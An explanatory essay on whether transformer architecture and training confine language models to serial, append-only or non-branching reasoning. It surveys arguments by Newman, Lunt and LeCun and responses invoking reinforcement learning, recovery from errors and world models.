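# Does the Architecture of Language Models Limit Them to Linear Reasoning?

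## How a language model produces text, and what "linear" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, a half-finished essay or a page of code, it predicts which small piece of text is likely to come next, adds that piece, and repeats. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Nearly all large language models use the same network design, the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017.

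Today's language models solve hard problems largely by writing out their reasoning before they answer. Some critics think this confines them to "linear" reasoning, in which one step follows another without revising earlier steps or considering alternatives. They also think the limit will remain no matter how large the models become. Others think that better training, a different design or outside tools can overcome it. Much of the dispute depends on how the models work, and one of the most repeated claims about how they work is wrong.

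### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) shows why with the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", which has 36 characters or seven words. Splitting text into characters makes sequences very long, while a fixed list of words has no entry for a new word. Models therefore usually keep common words whole and split other words into fragments such as "ing", "pre" and "cious".

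The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, counting both the user's text and the model's own output. ChatGPT launched with a window of 8,192 tokens, or about 15 pages, according to Understanding AI's *Why large language models struggle with long contexts*. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a window of one million tokens, though a window's size doesn't show how well a model uses the text in it.

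Inside the network each token becomes a list of numbers, a vector, and the vectors pass upward through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. One is attention, which brings in information from elsewhere in the text. Each position computes a query vector q, and every position it may look at offers a key vector k and a value vector v. The better a key matches the query, the more of its value the position takes in:

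weight on position t = exp(q·kₜ/√d) / Σᵤ exp(q·kᵤ/√d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. In a model that generates text, a mask hides later positions, so information travels only from earlier tokens to later ones. The other part of the layer is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately.

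After the top layer, the network turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This run from bottom to top is called a forward pass. In Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode, it is a loop from layer 1 to layer L, and L is the same for a trivial question as for a hard one. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126.

The software then picks a token, either the most probable one or a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and runs the network again. This process is called autoregressive generation. The network can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel because they are already in the text, but it normally can't compute the tenth token of its output until the software has picked the ninth. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a lightweight add-on module that guesses some tokens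 ahead, after which the model checks the guesses in parallel. This saves time, but each token still depends on the ones before it.

### Two stages of training

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model assigns probabilities to the next token of an existing text, and an algorithm changes the parameters slightly to make the token that came next more probable. DeepSeek pretrained the larger of its V4 models on 33 trillion tokens.

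Reinforcement learning comes later, usually after fine-tuning on selected examples. The model writes text, a program or another model scores the result, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring text more likely. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a change in the source of the training signal. When pretraining was followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, nearly all of the signal came from data that people had written or judged. Newer reasoning models rely heavily on rewards for correct outcomes. In its pure form, this kind of training grades the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, only through its effect on the result.

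### What a new token can read

According to many accounts, a language model forgets everything between one token and the next. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a blog post arguing that language models will plateau, Lunt describes the model's working memory as "completely wiped" each time it produces a token. Lunt compares this to a person who writes down one word every ten seconds, each time losing all memory of the problem and keeping only the words on the page.

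Lunt's comparison doesn't fit transformers, which store far more for each token than the token itself. As the network processes a token, each layer saves the keys and values it computed at that position in the key-value cache, where the attention of later tokens reads them. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) describes this cache as written once per token and read forever after, and gives a formula for its size. In Llama 3 70B, each of the 80 layers stores eight key vectors and eight value vectors per token, with 128 numbers in each vector. That makes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 numbers per token, or 327,680 bytes at two bytes each. The written token, if chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, carries at most about 17 bits.

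Newer models store less data about earlier text. Zhao and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek-V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. In DeepSeek-V4, some layers merge the entries of every four tokens into one and others merge every 128, while a short stretch of recent text stays uncompressed. The model can still use distant text when processing a new token, but only in compressed form.

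Some evidence suggests that models can use these stored states. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters could detect concepts injected into its earlier context. A network that started each token from the words alone could not detect such an injection. By default, the model's written answers denied that anything had happened, even though its internal layers showed clear signs of detection. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%.

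The earlier states would be available even without the cache, because running the same tokens through the network again reproduces the same values. The objection that the cache only saves time is therefore correct, but it doesn't show that those states are lost. Lunt's picture does fit a couple of narrower cases. The numbers inside a feed-forward network are discarded once it has passed its output on, so the model may have to repeat some of that work for later tokens. In ordinary chat, DeepSeek-V4 also discards the reasoning from earlier turns when a new user message arrives, though it keeps that reasoning when working with tools. This loss comes from an easily changed rule about what text the model is given.

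The architecture restricts which earlier results each layer can read. At a new position, layer 61 can read what layer 60 produced at earlier positions, but not what layer 61 or any higher layer produced there. If token positions run from left to right and layers from bottom to top, information can move straight up or up and to the right, but never straight across or down.

People who follow the field closely have got this wrong. In *My model of what is going on with LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wyeth (2025) argued that next-token training makes deliberation across tokens "essentially impossible". A reader drew the grid of positions and layers to show that later tokens use earlier internal states, and that training rewards states that help with tokens far ahead. Wyeth agreed, and concluded that a model must be able to consider a text in more depth as the text gets longer. Another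 reader pointed out that no path through the grid has more steps than the model has layers, which Wyeth also conceded. On this corrected view, models can remember most of their earlier thinking, but "they just don't get additional time to build on it".

### Counting the steps

Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computing steps in which each step depends on the result of the one before. If each layer counts as one step, a model with 100 layers has a serial depth of at most 100 within a single forward pass.

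Suppose layer 60 of a 100-layer model computes a useful result while processing a word in the prompt. Both the next position and one 5,000 tokens later can use that result from layer 61, so each has 40 layers left to build on it, and the longer distance adds none. If the model writes the result down, however, the written token enters at layer 1 on the next pass, and all 100 layers are available again. Writing 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes in sequence, which allows a chain of up to 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 steps.

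*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same thing in terms of shape. A longer input makes the computation wider, but only feeding output back in as input makes it deeper. Korbak and colleagues note that in a standard transformer, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the chain of thought.

A model might complete "23 + 15 =" in one pass, but Lunt gives a harder example, the Collatz problem. Starting from 27, you halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, and count the steps until you reach 1. This takes 111 steps, and GPT-3 has 96 layers. Lunt argues that the model could not produce the answer as the next token unless it had memorized it. The comparison is rough, since nobody knows that one layer handles one step. But if the model writes down each number as it goes, each pass has to do only a small part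 of one halving or tripling.

The figure of 100,000 is an upper limit. A model may fall well short of it because only the information in the written tokens returns to the bottom layer. The theoretical paper *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) shows that a deeper model can always simulate one that writes N tokens, if its depth grows N-fold, but a shallow model that writes tokens can't always match a deep one efficiently. Even so, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that written steps let a model with a fixed number of layers solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

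Each layer also involves many arithmetic operations, so 100 layers amount to far more than 100 operations. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures depth in elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, instead of layers. It reports that a single pass through Google's Gemma 3 models has a depth of at most 4,490 in the smallest model and 11,662 in the largest.

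### Three senses of "linear reasoning"

Critics who call a language model's reasoning linear can mean any of three things, and they often mean more than one at once. None of the three concerns linear algebra, though transformers do a great deal of it, with nonlinear functions in between.

Reasoning can be serial, with each step depending on the result of the one before. In long division, you need the remainder from the first digit of the answer to work out the second.

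"Linear" can mean append-only, so that nothing already written can change. Someone speaking on live radio can say "sorry, I meant Tuesday", but the audience has already heard "Monday". In autoregressive generation, the model can likewise write that its last step was wrong, but the wrong step stays in the context, and the model can still attend to it when generating later tokens.

Linear reasoning can also mean non-branching reasoning, which explores no alternatives. A driver reasons this way when they take the first route that comes to mind without considering others.

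A process can easily have some of these properties without the others. A person solving a sudoku in ink guesses a digit, follows the consequences until two sevens land in one row, crosses out the attempt and returns to the guess to try another digit. The work is serial and append-only, since the crossed-out figures stay on the page, but it still branches. Returning to an earlier point like this is called backtracking, and token-by-token generation doesn't prevent it. In its most intensive reasoning mode, *DeepSeek-V4* adds an instruction that the model write out every "considered alternative, and rejected hypothesis". Writing out each attempt in turn takes longer than running them in parallel. Ten approaches of 200 tokens each take the time of 2,000 tokens in sequence, while a system that ran all ten at once would need only the time of 200.

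Published arguments tend to mix these senses. Lunt, under the heading "LLMs Are Also Too Linear", complains within two paragraphs that information goes through one layer and then the next (serial), that each token is "locked in" (append-only), and that people, unlike models, explore many paths and backtrack (branching). Lunt attributes these problems to a lack of recurrence, meaning loops that feed a network's internal state back into it. This use of "linear" is defensible, but so is that of Understanding AI, which calls the older recurrent networks "inherently linear" because they had to finish with one word before starting the next, and credits the transformer with removing that bottleneck.

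### Scale of what?

The claim that models will stay linear "regardless of scale" has a similar problem, because at least five different things can grow.

Most people have parameters in mind when they talk about a model's size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. But a model with more parameters doesn't necessarily have more layers. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and 61 layers, while GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and 96 layers. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound on depth is only about 2.6 times as high. A claim that extra parameters do little to lengthen the chain of steps a model can carry out without writing them down would be close to right.

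Adding layers lengthens that chain in direct proportion, though any given model still has a fixed number of layers. More training changes what the layers compute, not how many there are, so the claim that no amount of training will help is about what models can learn, and we can't settle it from the architecture alone. A longer context window makes room for more written steps but barely affects the depth of one pass. In the largest Gemma 3 model, doubling the window adds 20 elementary operations to a chain of more than 11,000.

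Serial depth grows fastest through written steps, because every extra token adds another pass through the stack. DeepSeek-V4, for example, has three reasoning-effort settings, which differ in how much the model writes before it answers. "Regardless of scale" is therefore false for serial depth if scale includes the amount of writing. It is true for the append-only property under all five meanings of "scale", since a model with more layers or more room to write still cannot remove a token it has written.

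## The case that architecture and training text confine models to linear reasoning

In April 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable AI model available to the public. It had earned the top score on nine Advanced Placement exams, yet it couldn't produce a three-digit prime number when the task required a little forethought. Steve Newman tried to explain this contrast in *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them* (2023), an essay on the blog Second Thoughts. Newman has nearly fifty years' experience as a programmer but says he has no conventional credentials in AI. He blamed both the model's architecture and its training text. Most later arguments that language models are limited to linear reasoning cite one of these two causes.

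### Newman: an uneditable transcript and finished text

Newman argued that GPT-4's architecture only lets it append words to "an immutable transcript", which is the append-only sense of "linear". He didn't claim that this made revision impossible. A model can write that it will redo a step, and it can plan and check its work in the transcript. But Newman considered a transcript such a poor structure for these jobs that the model would "always be working at a disadvantage".

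Most training text shows the end product of thought. A reader of a published essay doesn't see the outline, the abandoned opening or the paragraph the writer moved twice. A model trained on such text gets little help in learning to plan, refine and double-check.

To test for forethought, Newman asked GPT-4 to pick three numbers that would form a prime when joined, and to get it right on the first try. It chose 2, 3 and 7 and said that 237 is prime. When Newman asked whether this was correct, it wrote that 237 is 3 × 79, apologized and offered 231, which is also divisible by 3.

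This failure is better evidence about training than about architecture. GPT-4 answered without searching first, but its design allowed it to write down a few candidates, test each one and then answer 241. An append-only transcript is adequate for such a small search.

Newman also changed the rules of the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, so that the cabbage had to go first. GPT-4 kept taking the goat first, as in the classic version, despite many corrections. When Newman ruled out the goat, it took the wolf. Newman concluded that GPT-4 could not break away from the solution it had memorized, and guessed that the training data contained few examples of people recovering from flawed reasoning.

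A third test compared GPT-4's answers with and without written steps. Newman asked it for the sum of three figures: how many letters "Afghanistan" has, how many zodiac signs there are, and how many astronauts have set foot on the Moon. GPT-4 wrote out 11, 12 and 12 and correctly added them to get 35. In a new chat, Newman asked for a single number with no working, and it answered 55. Two further attempts gave 43 and 63. Newman explained that the model does a fixed amount of computing per word and needs extra words to do more, and described the train of thought in language models as "an external organ".

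This evidence comes from only one question and a handful of attempts, but it fits what we know about serial depth. It also complicates the case against linear reasoning, because the fix for GPT-4's failure was more serial, append-only text.

Newman turned to memory in a follow-up essay, *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Newman objects that everything the model writes, important or not, goes into the token buffer (Newman's term for the model's context), and that the model can't edit or delete any of it. When the buffer fills up, the oldest tokens drop out first, whatever they contain.

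Newman considered other places to keep information. A model's parameters don't change after training. A vector database, which retrieves passages by similarity of meaning, gives the model no way to reorganize what it holds. If a chatbot stored its conversations there and tried to keep a to-do list, a note to do a job and a later note that it was done would both stay forever, so finished jobs would pile up among the unfinished ones. Software tools could in principle let a model update a proper database, but Newman thought that teaching it which commands to issue and when would take a major advance in training.

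### Other verdicts on GPT-4

Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft had reached a similar conclusion in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), which tested an early version of GPT-4 and devoted section 8 to the limits of its autoregressive design. The model did better at arithmetic and at counting prime numbers with written intermediate steps than without them. In a passage that Second Thoughts quotes, the researchers blame "a local and greedy process of generating the next word", where "greedy" means taking what looks best at each step without regard to the whole. They expected the model to have trouble with complex or creative problems "which cannot be approached in a sequential manner".

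*GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) reports another arithmetic failure. GPT-4 had to choose two numbers between 1381 and 1453 and multiply them. It picked 1405 and 1421 but gave their product as 1,996,025 instead of 1,996,505. The paper also calls it "naive" to expect general-purpose language models to plan with any success.

These tests are dated because they cover one model in 2023, before developers used reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of thought. We also can't tell from tests of a single model which of its faults came from the architecture. An error in multiplication, for example, might come from too few layers, poor training or the lack of written working.

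*The Limitations of GPT-4*, a post on LessWrong, goes further than Newman on architecture. It argues that the limited number of processing steps per token puts "a hard cap on sequential thought", and gives this as one reason not to expect AGI from scaling up GPT-4. Commenters replied that written reasoning and scratchpads get around the cap. The author answered that looping through written tokens is "fundamentally impoverished" compared with real recurrence, because the model has to reduce a complex, many-dimensional state to a piece of text at each step. This objection is stronger than the cap itself because it applies however many steps the model takes.

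### Lunt: networks too wide to think deeply

Lunt made a fuller architectural argument in 2025, based on a distinction between shallow and deep thinking. Shallow thinking is recall plus step-by-step processing. In deep thinking, the unconscious mind searches through many ideas, perhaps in parallel, and makes a new and useful connection. Lunt credits deep thinking with clever jokes, good business ideas and scientific breakthroughs, and thinks nearly all recent progress in AI has been in shallow thinking.

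According to Lunt, the shape of the network explains this. GPT-3's 96 layers limit the steps it can take for each token, but the network is 49,152 artificial neurons across at its widest point. That width gives it so much storage that it can memorize patterns separately, without deriving general rules from them. Such a model might learn that correlation isn't causation once for psychology research and again for software testing, without forming the general idea. Lunt describes the result as "10,000 morons stapled together" instead of the single genius people had hoped for. Lunt thinks such a model has difficulty connecting distant subjects because the links between them were never built.

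The two complaints don't fit together very well. Lunt counts all arithmetic as shallow thinking, "however complex", and says models do shallow thinking well. Yet the Collatz problem, Lunt's example of a calculation too long for 96 layers, is arithmetic. It shows that a single pass has limited depth, but it doesn't connect that limit to jokes or discoveries.

Commenters disputed the argument about shape. A person can react consciously in about 200 milliseconds, and a neuron takes about one millisecond to influence its neighbors, so a conscious reaction can involve a chain of at most 200 neurons. By that measure the brain is much wider than GPT-3 and not obviously deeper. Lunt replied that nobody does deep thinking in a fifth of a second, and that brains are recurrent, so signals can circulate for much longer. This reply is fair, but it bases the objection on recurrence instead of width.

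Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 forecast that Lunt was criticizing, replied by changing Lunt's comparison of a language model to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds. He accepted the memory loss for the sake of argument, but gave the person a brain implant that writes thoughts to a text file and displays it in front of their eyes. This would be miserable at first, but after years of practice the person would learn to think through the text, less efficiently than an ordinary human though far better than at the start. Kokotajlo agreed that models repeat a lot of computing between words. He replied that the first airplanes were terrible too, and that the first AI system to outperform the best human programmers needn't be efficient.

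Another commenter argued more generally that proofs of a limit tend to show that language models can't do something by one particular means, and that people then read them as showing that the models can't do it at all. Many earlier claims about architectural limits had failed, the commenter added, so anyone making a new one has to show how it differs from those.

Lunt conceded in reply that "basically any architecture is technically sufficient if you scale it up enough." Lunt accepts that an enormous ChatGPT with vast amounts of data and gigabytes of stored text would eventually be superintelligent, but expects the necessary scale to be far too expensive. This changes the claim from one about what the architecture can do to one about cost, which is harder to settle in advance.

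In the same exchange, Lunt began to emphasize learning more. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, discovered its strategies by playing against itself during training. Lunt argued that solving a new hard problem requires the same kind of extensive exploration, and that language models explore this way during training but very little when they are used.

Lunt then tried to measure the difference in a small experiment, *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*. The players were four OpenAI models, a program that made random moves, and five people who took turns as a single player. They played 90 matches of chess, Go on a small board, Connect 4, and an invented counterpart for each. Lunt predicted that the models would do worse against humans on the more complex games.

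| Games | Most recent model (GPT-5), points out of 10 | Humans, points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Connect 4 and its counterpart | 10 | 5 |
| Small-board Go and its counterpart | 9 | 9 |
| Chess and its counterpart | 8 | 9.5 |

The results follow the pattern Lunt predicted, though humans led by only 1.5 points in the chess-like games. GPT-5 also finished first overall, with 27 points out of 30 to the humans' 23.5. Lunt also predicted that the models would do better at the classic games than at the invented ones, as they should if they were relying on memorized strategies, but they did not.

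Lunt thought the design unfair to the humans, because each of them played each game only once. Over a hundred games a person would keep improving, while the models have no "online learning", meaning that their parameters don't change as they play. *The Limitations of GPT-4* had made the same complaint, that people often keep an insight for life but GPT-4 learns nothing lasting from the problems it solves. This lack of lasting learning may be a serious limit, but it isn't linearity in any of the three senses, because a model with fixed parameters can still branch and backtrack, and constantly updating the parameters wouldn't prevent a model from writing one token after another.

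### LeCun: errors that compound

Yann LeCun, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has the most quoted argument for a permanent limit. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model errs on one token in 1,000, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. Halving the error rate raises the first figure to 61%, but only doubles the length at which an answer has an even chance of being correct, from about 700 tokens to about 1,400. For a 90% chance of getting 100,000 tokens right, the model could make only about one error in a million tokens. In posts reproduced on a Japanese notes page titled *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), LeCun grants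 that training can reduce the error rate, but writes that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". His solution is to stop generating text autoregressively.

The algebra is right. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun acknowledged to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that independence was a strong assumption.

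The assumption about recovery matters most, because even a small chance of recovery removes the exponential collapse. Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model that moves between two states, on track and off track, and has some chance of getting back. Suppose it goes off track at one token in 1,000, as before, but once off track has a 1% chance per token of returning. In the long run it will be on track about 91% of the time, whereas under LeCun's formula that figure would fall to zero. The 1% is invented, and Miranda proposes the comparison as an experiment without reporting a result.

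In *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, another LessWrong post, a commenter says that written reasoning is a decisive counterexample to LeCun's argument. A model can write a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it, so its chance of being wrong rises and then falls. LeCun's formula counts that text as a failure because it contains an error, even though it gives the reader the right answer in the end.

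The error rate also varies between tokens. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that reliability over a long text depends on a few decision points. If 20 of 1,000 tokens matter, and the model gets each of those wrong 1% of the time, it will get all 20 right 82% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens mattered and had the same error rate, it would get them all right about 0.004% of the time. They also find that mistakes at the important points tend to differ between attempts, which is why a majority vote over several attempts recovers so much accuracy.

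That errors depend on one another doesn't always help the model, though. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough formula for mistakes that stay in the context and make further mistakes more likely:

qₜ ≈ q̄(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

Here qₜ is the chance of failure at step t, q̄ is that chance when every earlier step is correct, and c is the influence of earlier errors. With q̄ at 1% and c at 0.05, the failure rate at step 50 would be about 11%. These values are illustrative, since nobody fitted the formula to data. The formula also has no term for corrections.

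*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) reports that models doing multiplication were more accurate and more confident about the last digit of the product when the digits before it were correct. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the numbers multiplied, so earlier mistakes in the answer shouldn't affect it. The result also suggests that the models' internal states differ after right and wrong digits, and a model needs some such difference to catch its own mistakes.

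*Contra LeCun* reproduces a summary by a supporter of LeCun's view, which makes the argument without the formula. During pretraining, a model is trained on text written by people. When it generates text, its input includes its own output, which differs slightly from human text, and the difference grows. In a chess commentary, it may write that the queen has been captured when it hasn't. Chess books don't contain that kind of mistake, so the model has no examples of how to continue from it and goes on as if the queen were gone.

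The supporter also gives a mathematical version of this argument. If the model's predictions differ from the process that produced human text, then a typical text from the model is less probable under the human process than under the model, and the ratio of the first probability to the second shrinks exponentially with the number of tokens. *Contra LeCun* replies that we only need text that makes sense, not near-copies of human text, just as a person raised on someone else's example will lead a different life without the difference being an error.

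The supporter also concedes that the problem "is not coming from the autoregressive part". If the training data contained enough of the model's own mistakes followed by corrections, the model would learn to correct small deviations and its text would stay coherent. The supporter doubts that such a dataset could exist, since it would need to be many times larger than the internet. So this version of LeCun's argument depends on Newman's premise about training text. It applies to models that learn purely by imitation, not to models that also learn from their own attempts through reinforcement learning.

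### The argument step by step

Nobody in this debate sets out the whole argument in one place. Put together from its strongest parts, it runs like this:

1. A model can carry out only a fixed number of steps per token, so a longer chain of reasoning has to pass through the text it writes.
2. The model can add to this text but can't change or delete any of it.
3. Hard problems require planning ahead, trying alternatives and abandoning the ones that fail.
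4. In an append-only text, mistakes and dead ends remain in view and lead to more mistakes, which makes it a bad place for that kind of work.
5. To overcome this handicap, a model would have to learn how to plan and revise in writing, but it learns from finished text, which hides both.
6. Language models therefore reason in a straight line, and fail at problems that need anything else.
7. More parameters, data and computing power change neither the fixed number of steps, nor the append-only text, nor the finished character of the training text.
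8. Language models will therefore remain confined to linear reasoning regardless of scale.

The phrase "regardless of scale" comes from step 7. The first two premises are true of standard transformers, and few people would dispute the third. The fourth and fifth are matters of degree, and the fifth applies only to training by imitation. Even if we accept all five, they support only a weaker claim than step 6, that models are handicapped at planning and revision.

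A permanent handicap doesn't set an upper limit on performance. A larger model may make fewer mistakes and get more done in each step, and so solve problems that a smaller one couldn't, while still writing append-only text. Step 8 therefore requires a reason why the handicap must always outgrow the improvement. LeCun's formula would provide one if models couldn't recover from their errors, because any error rate above zero would then make a long enough answer almost certainly wrong. Without that assumption, the argument supports only Newman's claim that models work at a disadvantage.

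### What the critics predicted, and who holds the view now

In 2023, Newman guessed that human-level performance on problems requiring higher-level cognition, memory and sustained thought was "probably at least a few years away", though a footnote adds that it could take decades or "mere months". The essay on memory says AI is "one or more breakthroughs away" from the fluid long-term memory it would need for deep work. Newman compared the missing piece to attention, which had given models a good short-term memory, and plainly thought someone could find it. *The Limitations of GPT-4* was originally going to conclude that very short timelines were unlikely, but because of rumors about an OpenAI project called Q*, it ends with an admission of not knowing.

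Lunt's original post also claims that superintelligent AI "won't happen at all until we switch architectures", and that by the end of 2027 people will broadly accept that language models are reaching a plateau. When pressed for a date by which AI would outperform the best human programmers, Lunt gave 2050, but called the estimate so uncertain that it was "essentially worthless".

LeCun is the only one of them who claims that the limit is permanent for all autoregressive models. He repeated in September 2025 that such models "are doomed", as PPC Land reported in *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. In 2026 he has talked more about the physical world. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build "world models", which learn to predict what happens in an environment, and that he still regards language models as a dead end. Brown University's account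 of a talk (2026) quotes him as calling the expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers an October speech in Seoul. In it, LeCun said that language models do very well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict. His example was that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. This argument differs from the one about compounding errors and is in tension with it. Programs and proofs are long, and one uncorrected mistake can ruin either, so compounding errors ought to do the most damage there.

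*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formally defends the older argument by deriving a bound on how often a model can produce an acceptable long text. The derivation assumes LeCun's premise that later tokens never undo an earlier error, and gives no new reason to believe it.

Other critics in 2026 make broader and looser claims. Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'* covers a survey of reasoning failures that attributes them to "an inability of holistic planning and in-depth thinking". Peiyang Song of Caltech, who co-wrote the survey, thinks that scaling alone is unlikely to fix every such failure, and that human-level reasoning may need changes to the architecture along with better training and world models. Song also calls language models "clearly part of the AGI picture". Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute goes further in the same article,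 saying that "we've basically found the limits of transformers" and that a chain of thought is next-token prediction made to look like reasoning. The second claim describes how a model produces its reasoning, but doesn't establish which problems that reasoning can solve.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus bases a similar conclusion on reliability. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he ruled out AGI in 2026 or 2027, described language models as still unreliable, and saw growing interest in systems that combine neural networks with classical, rule-based AI. Song and Marcus both doubt that scale alone will be enough, but language models might still overcome their limits through other changes.

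## The case that training, redesign or tools can remove the limits

People who expect AI to get past these limits disagree about how. Some think ordinary language models only need better training. Others accept much of the case against transformers and want a different kind of network. A third group thinks we should judge the whole system rather than the network alone, because a working model can also use files, programs and copies of itself. These views can overlap, but only those who want a new network think the append-only transcript must be replaced.

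### Better training

Newman complained that finished essays hide their authors' drafts. Defenders of training reply that a model can write its own drafts. It can produce sentences like "Wait, that is wrong," and some of its training text contains them. Pretraining gives it little practice in deciding when to write them, but rewarding correct answers could provide that practice.

Nobody has to collect the enormous dataset of mistakes and corrections that LeCun's supporter thought impossible. A model can produce the examples itself during reinforcement learning, and they concern the mistakes it really makes. In an invented example, a model has 1,000 attempts at problems with known answers and makes a mistake in 500 of them. In 490 of those it carries on regardless and gets the wrong answer. In the other ten it writes "wait, that is wrong" and goes back, and six of the ten reach the right answer.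 Every rewarded attempt that included a mistake therefore also included a correction, so reinforcement learning trains the model to correct itself more often.

On this view, the model uses the transcript as working memory. The programmer who blogs as antirez describes chain of thought as partly "a form of internal search". Writing brings relevant information and concepts into the context window, where the model can use them in its answer.

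Other defenders object to the phrase "just next-token prediction". Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that it confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but people don't think about either when they do a math problem. The post adds that, according to a leading theory in neuroscience, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, so prediction can't be what separates machines from people.

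Its example is a study of how Anthropic's Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude must track how many characters the line already holds. Giving each possible count its own dimension would take 100 dimensions for a 100-character line, while a single dimension would be too imprecise. Claude instead represents the count along a spiral in six dimensions, and compares quantities by rotating such curves. Next-token training produced this mechanism without anyone specifying it.

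This is a good answer to Nanni, who dismissed chain of thought as just next-token prediction. But it doesn't affect the limit on serial depth, which training can't change.

It is harder for this camp to say how far training with rewards can go, because someone or something has to grade the answers. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That covers a lot, including much of AI research, but not work whose quality nobody can check quickly.

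Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doesn't think it shows that AGI has arrived. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus argues that a general intelligence wouldn't have needed a guide. This is a reasonable point about independence, but it gives little support to the claim that language models can't sustain a long argument, because Claude contributed to one of the hardest arguments in mathematics.

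### A different network

LeCun is a critic of language models but not of neural networks, and he thinks machines will eventually surpass human intelligence. He describes his preferred design in 网易's *LeCun：AI 研究者应放弃四条技术路线，别把重点放在 LLM 上* (2026), a Chinese transcript of a talk he gave to robotics researchers on November 12. A machine facing a complex task, he says, should predict the consequences of its possible actions and then search for those that achieve its goal, rather than produce an action directly from one pass through a network.

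The component that makes the predictions is a world model. As LeCun explained in the lecture that Brown University reported, it takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow:

next state = f(current state, action)

Before it acts, the system plans by applying f repeatedly to a proposed sequence of actions, scoring how close the predicted result comes to the goal, and adjusting the sequence or trying another. It can branch and revise without having to include rejected plans in its output.

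LeCun worked on such models for more than 15 years and says he failed for the first ten, as he told the investor Annelies Gamble. He had been trying to predict video pixel by pixel. If you balance a pen upright on your hand and let go, anyone can predict that it will fall, but not in which direction. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, describes his solution, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. It turns what it observes into an abstract representation, leaves out details that nobody could predict, and makes its predictions there. (Gamble's firm has a stake in LeCun's company, AMI Labs.)

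The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that a JEPA system called V-JEPA 2-AC needs about 16 seconds to plan each action, while planning by generating pixels takes about four minutes. This comparison is with other world models, so it doesn't show how JEPA compares with a language model on a problem in words. The survey also describes a version of JEPA that can represent several possible futures at once, but researchers have so far tested it only in theory and on toy problems.

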